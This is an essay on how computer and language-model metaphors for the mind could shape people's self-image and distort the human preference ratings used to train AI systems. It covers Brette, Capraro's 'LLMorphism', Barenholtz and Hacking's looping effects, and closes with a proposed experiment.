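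Brette points out that a system can follow exact laws without running an algorithm. The planets, for example, don't work through a list of instructions. Researchers can use an algorithm to simulate Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse, but the nerve doesn't calculate anything. Simon thought a program could be a theory of the mind. Brette could agree and still deny that every good theory of the mind is a program.

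A value learner could still use the noisy-rational formula if all of this were true, because the formula only describes how often people choose each option. Richards and Lillicrap's conclusion that the brain is a machine that can run any program would be no evidence that people have a reward function, since such a machine can pursue any goal or none.

Another of Brette's arguments is more awkward for value learning. Someone who models a neural network usually chooses to hold the connection strengths fixed while the activity varies, but in a brain the connections change too. Most value learners likewise hold a person's reward function fixed while the person's behaviour varies. This works for predicting what someone will eat for lunch. But a new father may come to love his daughter through months of feeding and carrying her. If the learner holds his reward function fixed over those months,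 it has to treat either his early indifference or his later devotion as a mistake.

Brette also rejects the idea that living things optimise. In a summary of his 2026 book, *The brain, in theory*, he lists optimisation among several concepts that neuroscientists took from engineering, and objects that nobody engineered living organisms. Nobody gave people an objective the way an engineer gives one to a robot, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require that, since it applies to anyone who chooses consistently enough. Evidence that people choose inconsistently is therefore a better objection to reward functions than the fact that nobody designed us.

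### Whom the metaphor helps and harms

Neuroscientists mostly argue about whether the computer metaphor is good for neuroscience. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, ask instead how it affects people outside the field. People use the metaphor in both directions, saying that they can't "process" something and that a laptop is "sleeping". Baria and Cross think this gives machines too much credit and human minds too little.

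They don't accept literal truth as a defence. A gun can be called a hole-puncher because it makes holes, but an institution that publicly campaigned to call it one would be responsible for what people did next. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who tells the public that the brain is a computer while using computer scientists' definition of the word.

Baria and Cross have weaker evidence that the metaphor causes harm. When COVID-19 vaccines arrived at Stanford's medical centre, front-line workers protested that hospital administrators were getting them first. The administrators blamed an "algorithm", a fairly simple formula that a few people had written, and the crowd swore at it. Baria and Cross wonder whether the workers would have been angry at the administrators instead if they had heard the word "formula". Perhaps they would have, but we can't know from one protest. Baria and Cross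 also cite experiments in which a single word, such as "virus" or "beast" for crime, shifted people's attitudes. Those experiments make the idea plausible, though none tested words about minds.

They quote a 1984 warning from Earl MacCormac that applies directly to value learning. MacCormac argued that if we say people and computers both have beliefs, we may start to assume that a human belief is only a disposition to act, because that is all a computer's belief is. The word "preference" carries the same risk. A programmer who defines a preference as a tendency to choose one thing over another can forget that a guest may want the last slice of cake and still leave it for someone else.

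Baria and Cross also think the metaphor draws on an old habit of ranking reason above emotion. A designer with that habit might treat whatever people choose while grieving or in love as noise. Some of these choices are noise, such as selling a house the week after a funeral and later regretting it. But a widow who keeps her husband's coat for twenty years is acting on a value, and an AI system that discounted emotional choices would advise her to get rid of it.

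### How people might come to see themselves as language models

Capraro's idea of LLMorphism, unlike the dispute about brains, concerns what ordinary people believe about themselves. LLMorphism is the belief that human thought works like a language model, and Capraro proposes two ways it could spread.

He calls one of them analogical transfer. When two things seem alike, people match up their parts and apply what they know about one to the other. Suppose a woman gets a well-written apology from her brother and later sees a chatbot write a very similar one. She knows the chatbot produced its apology by predicting words, and begins to suspect that her brother did too. She is wrong to infer how he thinks from what he wrote, because he may have lain awake feeling guilty before writing it.

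The other mechanism is metaphorical availability. Words such as "prompt", "hallucination" and "training data" have become common, so they come to mind when people talk about themselves. Someone who gets a date wrong may say that he hallucinated it. Capraro thinks the two mechanisms reinforce each other, but the words can also spread among people who don't believe they are language models. A survey that counted how often people use these words would therefore overestimate how many hold that belief.

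Boing Boing's *The case for thinking of yourself as a meat-based language model* (2026) describes an essay by Arturo Nereu, who has read more than 300 books in five years and remembers almost none of them in detail. He once got halfway through a book before realising that he had already read it. The books still influence his decisions, but he can't say which idea came from where. The more he uses AI tools, the more this reminds him of a language model, though he doesn't quite conclude that people are language models. Readers were forgetting books long before chatbots existed, so the comparison gives Nereu a new way to describe the experience but doesn't explain why he forgets.

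Capraro distinguishes LLMorphism from both computationalism and predictive processing. Computationalism is the scientific thesis that thinking is information processing, and it doesn't depend on any resemblance between minds and language models. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Many versions of it treat the body and its movements as central, and none implies that understanding is just generating text.

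Capraro's definition of LLMorphism as a bias is a problem because someone might conclude, after studying the evidence, that people do think rather like language models. He proposes to measure LLMorphism with a questionnaire about beliefs such as that speech is next-word prediction, or that people make up the reasons for their actions afterwards. But he also cites research showing that people often have little insight into why they judged as they did. Someone could therefore score high either by drawing careless conclusions from chatbot apologies or by reading psychology research carefully. To distinguish the two, researchers would also have to ask people why they hold these beliefs.

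Capraro expects people with these beliefs to rely more on fluent language as a sign of understanding. If he is right, RLHF raters who hold them will give higher scores to fluent but wrong answers. It is hard to guess how many raters that would be. Capraro thinks heavy use of language models could strengthen the belief, or weaken it by making the differences between people and models more obvious. He also suggests that nurses, therapists and people who teach small children will resist it, since much of their work has little to do with producing text. A developer who hired only people who work with chatbots all day might get different ratings from one who also hired nurses.

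### The case that human language does work this way

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz thinks people produce speech in much the same way. He limits this claim to language. In his view, the language system exists alongside an "animal" intelligence that perceives and feels.

His main argument is that language models learn to write fluently from text alone, so text must contain enough structure to generate more text. He argues that it would be very surprising to find that structure in text if human speech came from a different process. He adds that people produce and understand sentences a bit at a time, find predictable words easier, and stumble over sentences that are easy to misread at first, such as "The old man the boats", in which "man" is a verb.

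These facts fit his theory, but they also fit the older idea that listeners build up a sentence's grammar as they go. On that account, people stumble at "the boats" because they have taken "man" for a noun and must start again. A weakness of the argument from fluent text is that a machine can match human performance using a very different method, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at chess.

Readers of Barenholtz's newsletter raised other objections. One, who had spent a lot of time learning languages, said that a learner tries to work out what the other person means, not which word comes next. Barenholtz replied that people make these predictions without noticing. The same reader asked what a human token would be, and he admitted that he didn't know, though he thought the details might not matter much. Another reader quoted the psychologist Keith Holyoak's observation that language models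 learn from vastly more text than any person does. Barenholtz answered that children get richer experience than text, and that how a system reaches its final state may be beside the point. The second claim is too quick, because a child who reaches fluency by such a different route may well end up with a different result. Barenholtz accepts that he still needs what he calls "killer experiments".

In *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* (2024), Bengio and Conitzer argue that when a fairly simple technique reproduces something people do, we learn that nothing more complicated is necessary, but not that people do it that way. They still suspect that far more of our speech is automatic than we like to think, including some of the reasoning behind it. Most people have caught themselves giving a standard answer to a question they hadn't quite listened to. Bengio and Conitzer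 don't know how much of our thinking is automatic, and say that experts disagree.

Either view would change how much a learner should trust what people say. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she is happy in her job. If Barenholtz is right, her language system may have completed a familiar sentence even though she dreads Monday. An interview about her values would record that sentence. Barenholtz thinks the language system exchanges messages with the rest of her mind, so her words would still be some evidence, but a good learner would also notice that she sleeps badly on Sundays. On Bengio and Conitzer's weaker claim, the risk of being misled is greatest when people answer quickly, as raters usually do. Asking the woman to describe her last week at work would probably help, since she is less likely to have a stock answer ready.

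### Rating one's own mind

Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, tested whether contact with a language model changes how people see themselves. Participants rated their own agency (ability to do things) and experience (ability to feel), and how far each is unique to humans. They then saw answers from a language model and repeated the ratings.

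Afterwards, people rated both their agency and their experience higher than before, but thought of both as less uniquely human. Capraro worries that we are beginning to attribute too little mind to ourselves, and the higher ratings are the opposite of what he fears. The fall in uniqueness fits his worry better, but only partly, because a person can think that machines have started to catch up without thinking any less of people.

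The higher self-ratings might come from contrast, if reading a chatbot's account of a sunset reminds people that they have seen one. They might also come from answering the same questions twice. Ruling that out would require showing that people who read something else in between, such as answers written by other people, don't change in the same way. The experiment also didn't ask whether people thought their own minds worked like language models, so while it is evidence that contact with a language model can shift how people describe themselves, it isn't evidence that such contact produces LLMorphism.

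### When a self-image changes the data

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases where classifying people changes them, and those changes then alter the classification. People can find out how others classify them and act differently as a result, whereas quarks behave the same way whatever physicists call them. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients learned what their doctors expected and their symptoms changed, and the doctors then changed their description of the condition to fit.

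Baria and Cross describe a different kind of loop in policing. A police force trains a system on its arrest records, sends officers where the system predicts crime, makes more arrests there and adds them to the records. Moving the officers changes the data even if the people in those neighbourhoods behave as before. In Hacking's loop, the people change, so better sampling would not fix it.

Value learning could produce a loop of Hacking's kind in four steps:

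1. People learn to describe themselves as language models, partly from talking to chatbots.
2. Some of them then give different ratings when they compare a chatbot's answers.
3. A reward model learns from these ratings, and the chatbot trained on it gives more answers that fit the new description.
4. People read those answers, and more of them take up the description.

Some evidence supports parts of this. The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues showed that a language model's answers can change how people describe their minds, although not in the way the first step requires. In other studies, a picture of the digestive system as a machine changed some people's choice of snacks, and volunteers who had learned a scoring rule stated different preferences. The third step is how RLHF works. But the most important link, from seeing oneself as a language model to rating answers differently, is a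 conjecture. When Capraro proposed LLMorphism in May 2026, he wrote that there was no direct evidence that it had any effects.

Even a small effect could matter. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister and asks why. The chatbot could answer that he was angry and should apologise, or that he was repeating a pattern from his training. If 550 of 1,000 raters prefer the advice to apologise, the reward model gives it a lead of ln(550/450), or 0.20. Now suppose 200 of the raters come to see themselves as language models. At first, 110 of them prefer the apology, the same share as in the whole group, but half of those 110 then switch to the other answer. Only 495 raters now prefer the apology, and the other answer leads by 0.02.

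Only 55 raters have changed their minds, but a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer will now tell every such user that he was repeating a pattern. Some of those users may become raters themselves. The developer would then see a growing preference for this kind of answer and could reasonably think the chatbot was getting better at giving people what they want. The risk is much smaller on less contested questions. If 900 of the 1,000 raters had preferred the apology, more than 400 would have had to change their minds to change the chatbot's answer. Replacing human raters with language models would not remove the problem, since a model trained on people's writing could pick up the same description from it.

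It is also unclear what the developer should do about ratings that have changed in this way. Marek, a hypothetical translator, used to say that he would hate to see machines translate novels. He now says he wouldn't mind, because he only predicts the next word himself. He may have thought about it and stopped caring. He may care as much as ever but feel that he no longer has a good reason to. Or he may be repeating a fashionable phrase. A developer using the noisy-rational model would treat all three cases alike and infer that human translation matters less to Marek than it did.

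Further questions would help separate them. If Marek still spends his evenings translating poems that nobody will pay for, he probably still cares. An interviewer could ask him about his favourite translation without mentioning machines, or ask again in six months. If he gave up the view as soon as he learned how differently people and language models acquire language, that would suggest he had held it because of a mistake. None of this would be conclusive, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to Marek's answers as much as to his behaviour, but it would be better than treating his first answer as a fact about his values.

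A researcher could test the missing link fairly cheaply. Capraro suggests exposing people to language models and then measuring how they describe human thought. A second stage could have the same people compare pairs of chatbot answers, after one group reads an essay arguing that people are language models, another reads about the differences, and a third reads about something unrelated. Some pairs would concern blame, effort or creative work, where the belief might matter, and others would concern things like train times, where it shouldn't. The researcher would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 49.5% on a single pair. Repeating the comparisons a month later would show whether the essay had a lasting effect.
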